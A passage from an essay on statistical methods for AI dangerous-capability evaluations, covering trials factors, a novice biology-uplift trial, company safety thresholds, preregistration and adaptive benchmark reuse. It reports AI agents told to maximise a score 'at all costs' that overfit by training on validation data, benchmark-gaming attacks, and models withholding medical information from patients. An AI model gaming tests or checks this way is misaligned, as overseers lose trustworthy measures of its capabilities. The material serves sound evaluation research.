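The evaluators also have to fix the number of trials in advance. Suppose they want to show that a model's failure rate is below 0.3%, and its true rate is exactly 0.3%. If they require 1,000 trials with no failures, the model will wrongly pass 5% of the time. But suppose that after one failure they extend the run to 1,580 trials, because one failure in 1,580 also gives an upper limit just under 0.3%. Each calculation is correct by itself, but with two chances to pass, the model wrongly passes 7.6% of the time.

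### Ten capabilities and one claim

Developers usually want to claim that a model is below the limit for every dangerous capability on a list. This might seem to need a correction for the number of tests, but it doesn't, provided that every test has to pass. Suppose the claim is false because at least one capability, number $j$, is above its limit. The developer can make the claim only if test $j$ wrongly passes, so

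$$P(\text{all tests pass}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ passes}) \le 0.05$$

This is true for any number of tests and however they are related. Statisticians call the procedure an intersection–union test.

The guarantee covers only the claim about the whole list. If a model had all ten capabilities and the tests were independent, it would have a 40% chance of wrongly passing at least one. A developer who then removed the safeguards for that capability alone would need to correct for multiple tests, because a model can have several dangerous capabilities at once, while a particle has only one mass.

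Requiring models to pass every test makes it harder for a safe one to qualify. Suppose a model's failure rate is 1 in 10,000 on each of ten tests, far below the limit of 0.3%. It will complete 1,000 trials of one test without a failure about 90% of the time, but will do so on all ten tests only 37% of the time. Its developer will be tempted to repeat whichever test it failed, but allowing repeats would also give a dangerous model extra chances to pass.

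Larger tests with an allowance for failures solve this problem. If the evaluators plan 3,000 trials per capability and allow up to three failures in each, a model at the limit still has less than a 5% chance of passing, and the safe model now passes all ten tests more than 99% of the time. The evaluators have to choose the allowance before the test, since one added after they see three failures gives no protection.

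### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could also help someone make a dangerous virus. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

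The participants attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus.

The researchers preregistered the trial. Participants necessarily knew whether they had AI, but the researchers hid this from the analysts and the staff who assessed the samples. Two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the groups together. The researchers registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had started but before unblinding. After the sessions ended, they also lowered the threshold for producing enough virus to a fifth of its original value, because the supplies they had provided made the original one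 unrealistic. By then they could have known how many samples would pass, but not which group had submitted them. This change would look suspicious if the trial had only been preregistered, but the blinding makes it fairly harmless.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three tasks. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not statistically significant, but the interval is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

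"No significant difference" is therefore much weaker than an exclusion. A regulator might have decided in advance that doubling a novice's chance of success would be unacceptable. The trial does not exclude a doubling, because the one-sided 95% upper limit calculated from the published interval is a ratio of about 2.2. With success this rare, the researchers would need about 500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of excluding a doubling if AI makes no difference.

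The researchers had planned for higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while a separate survey of experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The five-sigma rule would suit a safety test badly. Even if AI had raised success from 18.8% to 40.4%, the expected result would have been about 3 sigma, and a five-sigma threshold would have missed the effect about 98% of the time.

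Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without ($p = 0.059$). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But Hong and colleagues chose that model after seeing the low success rates, and attendance could have depended on whether AI was helping.

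Participants may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Some models gave wrong DNA sequences. A better-trained user or a newer model could do better, so a limit from this trial would apply only to novices like these using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

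### Capability thresholds in company policies

An AI company that sets a capability threshold before testing a model is doing something similar to preregistration. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, which defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

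The companies state most of these thresholds in words. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it judges the risk "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches one of the "critical capability levels" if it helps people with modest resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons.

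A threshold defined in words can cover dangers that a single number would miss, but it leaves evaluators room to interpret a result after seeing it. An evaluator could reasonably decide either way on whether the 1.4-fold increase that Hong and colleagues estimated counts as "meaningful" help, and the company would probably prefer that it didn't.

Anthropic has set numerical thresholds for individual tests. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, it said that a model would pose an acceptable risk if it multiplied people's scores at planning to acquire a biological weapon by up to 2.8, and would add significantly to the risk if it multiplied them by five or more. In a small trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic decided that this was too close to 2.8 to rule out the dangerous capability and applied stricter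 safeguards as a precaution. This follows the logic of an exclusion in physics, since an estimate just below a limit does not show that the true value is below it.

The companies mostly judge the results themselves. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards and then advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the company write risk reports and includes rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. Outside review helps most if the reviewers know beforehand what result would count as crossing the threshold.

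The policies have changed often. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy in February, saying it had learned about the benefits and shortcomings of earlier versions, and had reached version 3.4 by July. GovAI thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. Some changes have come close to a release. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for models at that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. This changed the required safeguards, not the capability threshold, and the timing doesn't prove that a test result prompted it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has been steadier, and in May 2026 the company said it was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

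Companies have to revise these policies as they learn more. To let outsiders judge a revision, they could report each new result under both the current version and the one in force when testing began. They should tell readers if a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. His doubt is serious for any threshold, because companies choose their tests with known routes to danger in mind, and a model that can invent a new weapon might do so by a route nobody thought to test. A limit from 1,000 clean trials applies only to the tasks in those trials, whatever sigma is chosen.

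### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Preregistration works best when the data don't exist yet, but researchers can query an AI model as soon as it is released. They can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon, pick the one that gives the desired result, and then "preregister" it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to address this in studies that use language models to label data. Researchers develop the method on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the real analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

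To test how well this works, Thomas and colleagues imagined two dishonest researchers, each trying to show an effect that did not exist. One wanted to show that AI had written many of 100 scientific peer reviews, all from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The other wanted to show that people ate fewer calories on the second of two days, using 100 pairs of food diaries in which the second day was lower about half the time. Both could choose among 11 configurations, which differed in prompt, settings or the number of items per request. A configuration counted as a successful "hack" if the model attributed at least 3% of the reviews to AI, or judged the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs.

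The researchers first tried every configuration on 14 existing models. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and six days later xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Only one of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model still worked on it. By the end of May, five more models had followed. Across all 20 models, 17 of 23 hacks in the peer-review task and 32 of 44 in the food-diary task failed on the next model with usable answers, just under three quarters in each task.

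These figures probably reflect noise more than hacking. A model that guessed randomly between the two days would reach 53% on 100 pairs about 31% of the time, so it would fail to repeat a "hack" 69% of the time. In the full table, 44 of the 184 usable results for the food diaries (24%) reached 53%. A configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, so success on one model was almost no help in predicting success on the next. Retesting on fresh data would probably have removed most of these hacks as well. Only two of the 184 results reached 59%, the threshold for statistical significance.

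The protocol could be less effective against a prompt that reliably pushes every model toward the same answer. It was also tested on only seven hacks. It stopped six of them, which gives an exact 95% interval of 42% to nearly 100% for the share it stops. But Thomas and colleagues found that it did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect. The protocol also prevents a researcher from searching for hacks on the new model itself. Someone free to do so could have found at least one successful hack on four of the six later models.

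Developers could easily adapt this to their own safety tests. They could settle the prompts, scaffold and scoring on the old model, register them, and then run the test once on the new model. They would need a rule for output that the scoring program can't read, because two of the 20 models gave no usable answers about the food diaries. For dangerous capabilities, they would also need permission to try harder if the old set-up failed to draw out what the new model can do. They could register this in advance, for example by allowing extra attempts that can only raise the measured capability.

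### What a list of deviations is worth

Many researchers depart from a registered plan, and readers can learn from the departures if they can see them. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether AI models withhold medical information that a patient needs. Its 60 scenarios include 22 pairs that present a similar case as either a patient's question or a doctor's consultation. Gringras scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, and answers to patients scored on average 0.38 points worse than answers to doctors. He registered eight hypotheses in advance and published a table of every departure from the plan.

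| Registered plan | What Gringras did | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Grade all 3,600 main responses in detail and exclude pilot data | Graded 245 of them and added 540 from a pilot | Over two thirds of the main scores come from the pilot |
| Exclude empty replies and average by scenario when testing each model for omissions | Gave empty replies the worst score and used individual replies | All six models showed the effect; under the plan, five did |
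| Test the patient–doctor gap in each model | Added a test of the average gap | The average was significant; three of five models were |
| Use a permutation test for two patterns of omission | Described the patterns | The hypothesis has no formal test |
| Check the main grader against physicians | Compared the physicians with a different grader | The main grader remains unchecked |

The unchecked grader, Claude Opus 4.6, is the most worrying of these, and it was also one of the tested models. On the seven answers that both it and two physicians graded, its omission scores averaged 1.43, while the physicians' averaged 0.14 and 0. A separate grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other, and it found a smaller overall gap of 0.22 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.36). For Claude Opus 4.6's own answers, the gap was 0.65 points when it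 graded itself and 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash graded them.

So the overall gap looks real, but it may be smaller than the main figure, and readers should not rely on the figures for individual models. Without the registration, nobody outside the project would have known that Gringras had planned to check the main grader. Two disappointing results also stayed visible because of the registration. Models with more safety training did not show larger gaps, though the test had little power with five models. Models also did no worse overall on the actions most likely to conflict with that training.

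Researchers who hold themselves to their plan can end up downgrading their results over a small lapse. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran four preregistered studies of software that searches for better prompts and settings for a model. In the fourth, they failed to record certain hashes before they began the replication, so they treated all its results, including the preregistered intervals, as descriptive rather than as formal tests. That seems stricter than necessary if the missing record didn't affect the results, but readers can judge for themselves.

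Hashes can also show whether someone has altered a plan. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts for each experiment in one file. A program compared the file with its recorded hash at every change and rejected silent edits. To correct a mistake, Zhang had to create a new version and flag the difference in the results. This guards well against gradual drift, but the owner of a private archive could rewrite its history. A public registry with its own time stamps is harder to falsify.

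### Whether AI research moves too fast for this

Some reasons for not preregistering are good. A new model can make a test obsolete within weeks. It may also answer in ways the evaluators didn't plan for, and following the plan could then mean publishing a score they know is wrong. Much of the most useful safety work is exploratory, because people find new kinds of failure by trying things and following up on odd results. Preregistration also doesn't fix a bad plan, such as the biology trial's, which assumed optimistic success rates.

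Preregistration doesn't have to be slow, though. Xu and Chen froze their four plans between 30 September and 3 November 2026, and each later plan could build on what they had learned. In the period Thomas and colleagues studied, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next eligible model. A developer testing its own model wouldn't have to wait.

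A plan also allows changes. Evaluators can fix a broken scoring program, disclose the fix, and report the result with and without it. If they expect many surprises, they can make their choices on disguised results instead. In the experiment on religion and well-being, this led to fewer departures from the plan.

A harder problem is that a researcher could secretly register many plans and publish only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates, and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes its registrations public. These safeguards work better against individual researchers than against a company with many employees and no obligation to use a public registry. A developer would be more convincing if it registered every test it plans to use for a release decision, and did so with an outside body that could later ask what happened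 to each one.

The objection about exploration is partly right. Someone who finds a dangerous prompt needs no registered plan, because others can try the prompt themselves. Evaluators need a plan to claim that a model is safe, or better than another, because others can't check such a claim by reading one reply. For a release decision, the plan could fit on a page. It would state the model version, the effort allowed for elicitation, the number of trials, the number of failures allowed, and what the developer will do if the model exceeds that number.

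## Using the same test again and again

A plan registered before the final test gives little protection if the developer has already spent months improving the model on the same questions. In this practice, called adaptive reuse, the developer tests repeatedly on the same data and uses each score to decide what to change next. Later versions of the model therefore come to depend on the particular questions in the test.

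Anyone can calculate how much luck inflates the best score among 20 finished variants, because the list of variants was fixed before any were scored. Adaptive reuse has no such list, because each variant after the first depends on the earlier scores. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist then at Google, points out that each such choice multiplies the number of analyses that could have followed. A developer who made 100 attempts followed one of a vast number of possible sequences, and nobody can say what results the others would have produced.

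### How random answers can score 60%

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Its operators keep the answers secret but report the score of every submission. Someone submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set has an expected score of 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so the best of the 100 will score about 54%.

The guesser can do much better by using all the scores:

1. Keep every set that scored 50% or more.
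2. Reverse every answer in the other sets, so that a set with 48% now has 52%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the 100 sets now give.

After the reversals, the sets score 51.3% on average. On a typical question, therefore, about 51.3 of the 100 sets are right, with a standard deviation of 5, and the majority is right about 60% of the time. For $k$ sets and $n$ questions, the majority vote scores about

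$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation on the right works when $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

| Random sets submitted | Best single set | Majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% | 50% |

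An ordinary trials factor is too small to correct for this trick. A score of 60% on 1,000 questions is 6.3 sigma above chance, with a p-value of about $10^{-10}$. Multiplying that by the 101 submissions still leaves a result beyond five sigma. The correct multiplier is the number of final answer sets the guesser might have submitted. The guesser used each of the 100 scores to decide whether to reverse a set, so there were $2^{100}$ possibilities, or about $10^{30}$. Multiplying by that number leaves no evidence of skill. Counting the possibilities works only because the guesser followed a mechanical rule. A developer who rewrites a prompt after a disappointing score can't list what they would have done after every other score.

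### How quickly the error grows

If $k$ submissions to a test of $n$ questions are fixed in advance, the error in the best score grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. If they are adaptive, meaning each can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. When the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, keeping the error the same requires twice as many questions if the submissions are fixed, and may require 100 times as many if they are adaptive.

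The operators can reduce this problem by revealing less. According to Hardt, a carefully guarded holdout (test data kept apart from the data used to build or tune a system) can stay reliable for a number of uses that grows roughly as the square of its size. A hundredfold increase in submissions would then require only ten times as many questions.

Hardt helped invent two algorithms that protect a holdout in this way. He offers them as an alternative to preregistration, which he considers too restrictive for most modern data analysis. Both algorithms let people explore freely but limit what they can learn from the holdout.

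### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, divide the data into a training set, which the analyst can inspect freely, and a holdout, which the analyst can reach only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. In an AI evaluation, a set of public practice questions could serve as the training set. When the analyst asks for a model's score, the algorithm does the following:

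1. It calculates the score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points plus some random noise, it reports the practice score. The analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If they differ by more, it reports the holdout score with fresh noise added and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the data. On a test with $n$ questions, one question can change a score by at most $1/n$, and the noise hides a change that small. The analyst therefore can't gradually work out the answers to individual questions, as an analyst using the majority vote in effect can.

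Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 20,000 random records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to any of them. They put half the records in the holdout. Their simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy measured on an ordinary holdout was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the measured accuracy was off by at most about 4 points. When 20 of the attributes did help predict the label, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

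The formal guarantee requires far more data. The theorem calls for about 70 million holdout questions to keep 1,000 answers all within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's settings for direct use, and their experiment used looser ones that the proof doesn't cover.

Thresholdout also has practical limits. A tolerance of 4 points is wider than the gap between many competing models. If a model has memorised the practice questions, its practice score will exceed its holdout score every time, and a few requests will use up the budget. That could happen quickly with a language model if the practice set is public.

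### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, aim for something easier. They designed their algorithm for competitions, in which people mainly need to know the best score so far. The operators choose a step size, and the Ladder handles each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the score without showing it.
2. If the score beats the displayed record by more than one step, it displays the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
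3. Otherwise it displays the old record again.

If the record is 70% and a submission must beat it by a full point to change the display, a score of 70.6% leaves the display at 70%, while a score of 71.3% raises it to 71%. The record can rise at most 100 times, and every other submission reveals only that it didn't beat the record by a full point. With $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the worst-case error scales as $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it grows only slowly as submissions are added.

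This guarantee is loose too, requiring roughly 350,000 questions for an error of at most 5 points over 1,000 submissions. The experimental evidence is more encouraging. Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard of 4,000 labels with a version of the majority vote that drops the low-scoring sets instead of reversing them. Scores on an ordinary leaderboard soon became badly inflated. The Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce for the best of the same number of random sets, even though Blum and Hardt had adapted the attack to the Ladder.

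In that experiment, the Ladder required each submission to beat the record by one standard error of the question-by-question difference, rather than by a fixed step. Blum and Hardt also used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. The ranking hardly changed, which shows that the Ladder need not spoil an honest contest. The result is not evidence that the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with.

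Participants can exploit the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Ladder also gives no score to a model that doesn't set a record. That is fine for a contest but not for a safety decision, which depends on the failure rate of the model the developer wants to release.

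Many AI benchmarks also report a score for each category, so that users can weigh coding, say, more heavily than translation. Developers can then try to get the top score in many categories at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that, in the worst case, the number of questions needed grows only as $\log k$ if the number of categories stays fixed, but as $\sqrt{k}$ if the number of categories grows in proportion to $\log k$.

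They demonstrated the danger on saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attacker submitted thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question to one of two existing models at random. The attacker then combined the routers by majority vote. They counted a false win when the combination ranked first on the reused questions but not on questions held back.

| Feedback to the attacker | False wins, average of four benchmarks | False wins on HELM Capabilities | The same, if only gains above 0.5 points count |
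|---|---|---|---|
| New records in the overall score | 48.5% | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| Category scores of any submission that no earlier one matched or beat in every category | 95.2% | 93.2% | 66.8% |

The last column shows why the Ladder announces a new best score only when it beats the old one by a set margin. Announcing every tiny improvement reveals a lot about the test. Requiring a half-point margin prevented most of the false wins when the leaderboard showed a single score, but it helped much less when the attacker could see scores by category. These results come from a deliberate attack with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

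### Why developers overfit less than they could

Evidence from real benchmarks is mostly reassuring. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new photographs. Models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. If reuse had caused the drop, much of the apparent progress should have vanished on the new photographs.

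In the same year, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They compared scores on the public leaderboard, which participants saw as they worked, with scores on a separate final test, and found little sign of serious overfitting. For language models, the best-known check is GSM1k, a set of new school arithmetic problems written in 2024 to resemble the popular GSM8K test. Only some models turned out to have overfit to GSM8K.

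Newer measurements cover AI agents that do the research themselves. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude train models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. An agent could make several hundred attempts at a task and saw a validation score after each. The researchers also scored the models on a separate holdout that the agents never saw, and the two scores stayed close throughout on all eight tasks.

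Their explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. After each improvement, a second agent summarised the method in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third tried to rebuild the model from only the summary and the training data. The rebuilt model came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can't carry much information about the quirks of a particular test.

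Bertran and colleagues also replaced the scores with one bit of feedback, which told the agent only whether it had beaten its own record. The agents did as well as before, or slightly better. This version of the Ladder makes the possible error easy to calculate. If an agent sets seven records in 50 attempts, the first attempt is automatically a record, and the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. With a validation set of 5,000 examples, a Bonferroni correction for all these possibilities limits the error of the seventh record to 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for classification tasks gave limits of 2.5 points or less, and the actual differences were at most 1.9.

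When the researchers gave the agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score "at all costs", the agents overfitted badly at 38 of 102 checkpoints, often by training on those examples. Rebuilding the model from a short summary caught all 38 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64. Developers could check their own agents this way. If a fresh agent can't reproduce a gain from a brief description of the method, the gain probably came from overfitting to the test.

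These results suggest that ordinary reuse does modest harm to large tests, but they don't show that a small, heavily used test is safe. The validation sets for most of the tasks held between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, while many tests of AI agents have 500 tasks or fewer. On 500 tasks, the limit of 4.7 points becomes 15. Language-model developers can also try far more prompts and scaffolds than a Kaggle team could, and they have more to gain from a high rank. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* calls tuning on the test set common practice, and adds that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every model in a comparison this way.

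### Looking again as data accumulate

Physicists reuse data in a milder way when they check a growing data set every few months. Each check includes the earlier data and is another chance for a fluke to cross the threshold. With a two-sided 5% threshold and a check after each of five equal batches, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%. Grosso and colleagues call this the "look-elsewhen" effect.

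With a five-sigma threshold, the risk of a false discovery stays small even after repeated looks at the data. After five looks, the chance of a five-sigma fluke at a given place is at most five times 1 in 3.5 million, or 1 in 700,000, which corresponds to about 4.7 sigma. Even continuous monitoring adds little risk. If someone checks after every observation, the largest significance they would typically see in $n$ observations grows only as $\sqrt{2 \log\log n}$. Taken literally, this formula reaches the 95% threshold of 1.645 sigma after about 50 observations, but 5 sigma only after a number of observations with more than 100,000 digits. Physicists also tend to analyse their data in a few large blocks, which limits the number of looks.

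AI evaluators who work at 95% confidence don't have this margin. Medical researchers, who have the same problem, plan a small number of interim looks at the data and use a stricter threshold at each. E-values allow more freedom in when and how often to look.

### E-values and the freedom to stop

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair, or worse than fair, if that hypothesis is true. The more the gambler wins, the stronger the evidence against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, however long the game goes on. For example, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is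 at most 5%.

In the earlier example, the evaluators want to show that a model fails in fewer than 0.3% of trials, so they bet that the true rate is 0.1%. After each trial, they multiply their money by the probability of the result if the rate is 0.1%, divided by its probability if the rate is 0.3%. A clean trial multiplies their money by $0.999/0.997$, or about 1.002, and a failure divides it by three.

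If there are no failures, they reach 20 units after 1,495 trials, about 50% more than the 1,000 they would need if they fixed the number in advance and allowed no failures. In return, they can continue after a failure, though they then need about 550 more clean trials. Unlike extending the fixed test, this method keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model at or below 5%, even if they decide after every trial whether to run another.

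The evaluators may also change the size of their bet in the light of earlier results, as long as they do so before the next trial. But e-values don't cover every adaptive choice:

| What the evaluators do | Do e-values allow it? |
|---|---|
| Stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough | Yes |
| Collect more data after an unclear result | Yes, if the trials are new |
| Change the bet between trials | Yes, if they set it before seeing the next result |
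| Report the largest of 20 e-values | No |
| Average 20 e-values with weights chosen in advance | Yes |
| Change the scoring rule after reading the replies | No |
| Tune the model on the questions and then bet on the same questions | No |

Averaging e-values already corrects for searching through many of them. If one of 20 e-values is 100 and the others are close to zero, the average is about 5, well short of the threshold of 20. Grosso and colleagues note that physicists have rarely used e-values so far and have little reason to when they analyse a fixed data set. E-values suit an AI test in which a program can keep drawing new prompts, but they don't help with a fixed set of 500 questions that the developer has already used.

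### When physicists train on the data they test

Physicists face almost the same problem of adaptive reuse when they train a neural network to flag unusual collisions. The network learns to distinguish real collisions from a sample of ordinary background. Physicists then keep the collisions that look least like background and check whether there are more of them than expected. If they use the same data for training and checking, the check will seem to confirm any chance fluctuation that the network has learned.

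In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) began by reproducing the problem without a neural network. They scattered 25,000 background events over a grid of 25 cells, picked the cell with the largest excess, and tested that cell on the same events. The p-values were much too small. Neural networks produced the same error. Training on one half of the data and testing on the other gave correct p-values but, as usual, reduced sensitivity.

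Many physicists try to avoid this loss with k-folding. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train a network on four and test it on the fifth, then rotate until they have tested every part. No network tests an event it trained on, and each part on its own gives a valid result. The combined p-values can still be too small, because the final calculation treats the results as independent even though each part also helped to train the networks that test the other four. A large fluctuation can therefore lead several networks to select the same region.

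*Unaccounted-for look-elsewhere effect in k-fold cross adaptive anomaly searches*, by Shyamsundar, Smith and Szewc, reports the same error in 100,000 simulated experiments and warns that physicists may be overstating their anomalies. Hein and colleagues found that splitting the data into more parts made the error worse, because the training sets then overlap more. They still consider k-folding a good compromise, because the error is usually small enough to correct with simulations and the networks train on 80% of the data instead of half. Stopping the training early reduced the error but made the networks worse at finding real signals.

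A developer with only 500 tasks might tune prompts in the same way, using four fifths of the tasks to choose a prompt and the rest to score it. Repeating this with each fifth held out in turn would give a score based on all 500 tasks, but the usual error bar could be too narrow. AI developers have no simulated background to measure the error with, but if a program does the tuning, they could rerun it many times on shuffled grades.

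### Where clean questions can come from

The simplest remedy is to split the test and use each part once, but smaller parts give less precise scores. If a model scores about 70% on a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points. Dividing the questions into ten sets of 100 raises it to 4.6 points for each set, which is too large to detect most improvements. It is more practical to split the test into two parts, one for unlimited tuning and one for a single final score. Kaggle works this way. In the contest that Blum and Hardt rescored, 3,600 examples supplied the public leaderboard and 8,400 decided the final ranking.

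A private test set, whether its owner stores it on a server or runs it in an enclave, keeps the questions out of a model's training data. This matters because some base models can recite test questions together with their answers, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found across 20 benchmarks. But secrecy alone does not stop adaptive reuse, since the guesser who reached 60% needed only the scores. The owner should therefore also limit the precision of the reported scores and how often each developer can use the test, counting all of a company's accounts as one.

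New questions solve the problem, provided that nobody used them to choose or improve the model. A particle accelerator produces new data by running for another year, while evaluators usually have to pay people to write and check new questions. A new set may also be harder than the old one, as the new ImageNet photographs seem to have been, so a lower score doesn't prove overfitting. To separate overfitting from added difficulty, evaluators could run both sets on several older models whose developers never used the old test. If those models lose 10 points on the new set and the latest model loses 13, overfitting may explain the extra 3 points.

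Generating questions by computer makes them much cheaper. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) uses dated sets of tasks in which models put text in order, fill gaps or predict what comes next. It distinguishes two reasons a model's score can be too high. The model may have seen the questions, which a new set prevents, or its developer may have trained it too heavily on that kind of task, which more questions from the same generator won't reveal. A program that only changes the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem has the same weakness, because a model can learn the template.

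| Remedy | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the existing questions | Larger error bars | Someone looks at the final part early |
| Limit feedback, as the Ladder does | Small gains stay hidden | Extra accounts; many categories |
| Keep the questions private | A trusted owner must run the test | Repeated scores reveal the answers |
| Write new questions | Time and money | The new set is harder or easier |
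| Generate questions | Checking that they are sound | Developers train for the generator |

These remedies work best together. A developer could tune freely on public or generated questions and occasionally check progress on a private set whose scores are reported only when they clearly improve. It could then use a new set once, for the release decision. If the model fails and the developer retrains it in response, that set has become practice material, so the developer needs another new set for the next decision.

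## Errors that blinding and trial counts cannot correct

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered, appeared to travel faster than light. OPERA's detector, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded some neutrinos from a beam produced at CERN, about 730 km away. They arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have in a vacuum. The physicists estimated the statistical uncertainty at 6.9 nanoseconds and the uncertainty from possible measurement errors at 7.4. These combine to about 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six sigma from the speed of light.

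The OPERA physicists analyzed their neutrino data blind. Until they had settled their method, they deliberately used out-of-date timing corrections from 2006, which made the neutrinos appear 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. They then applied the current corrections, which removed 987.8 of those nanoseconds and left 60.7. The result needed no trials factor because they had measured a single number, but it was still wrong.

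### A loose cable and a fast clock

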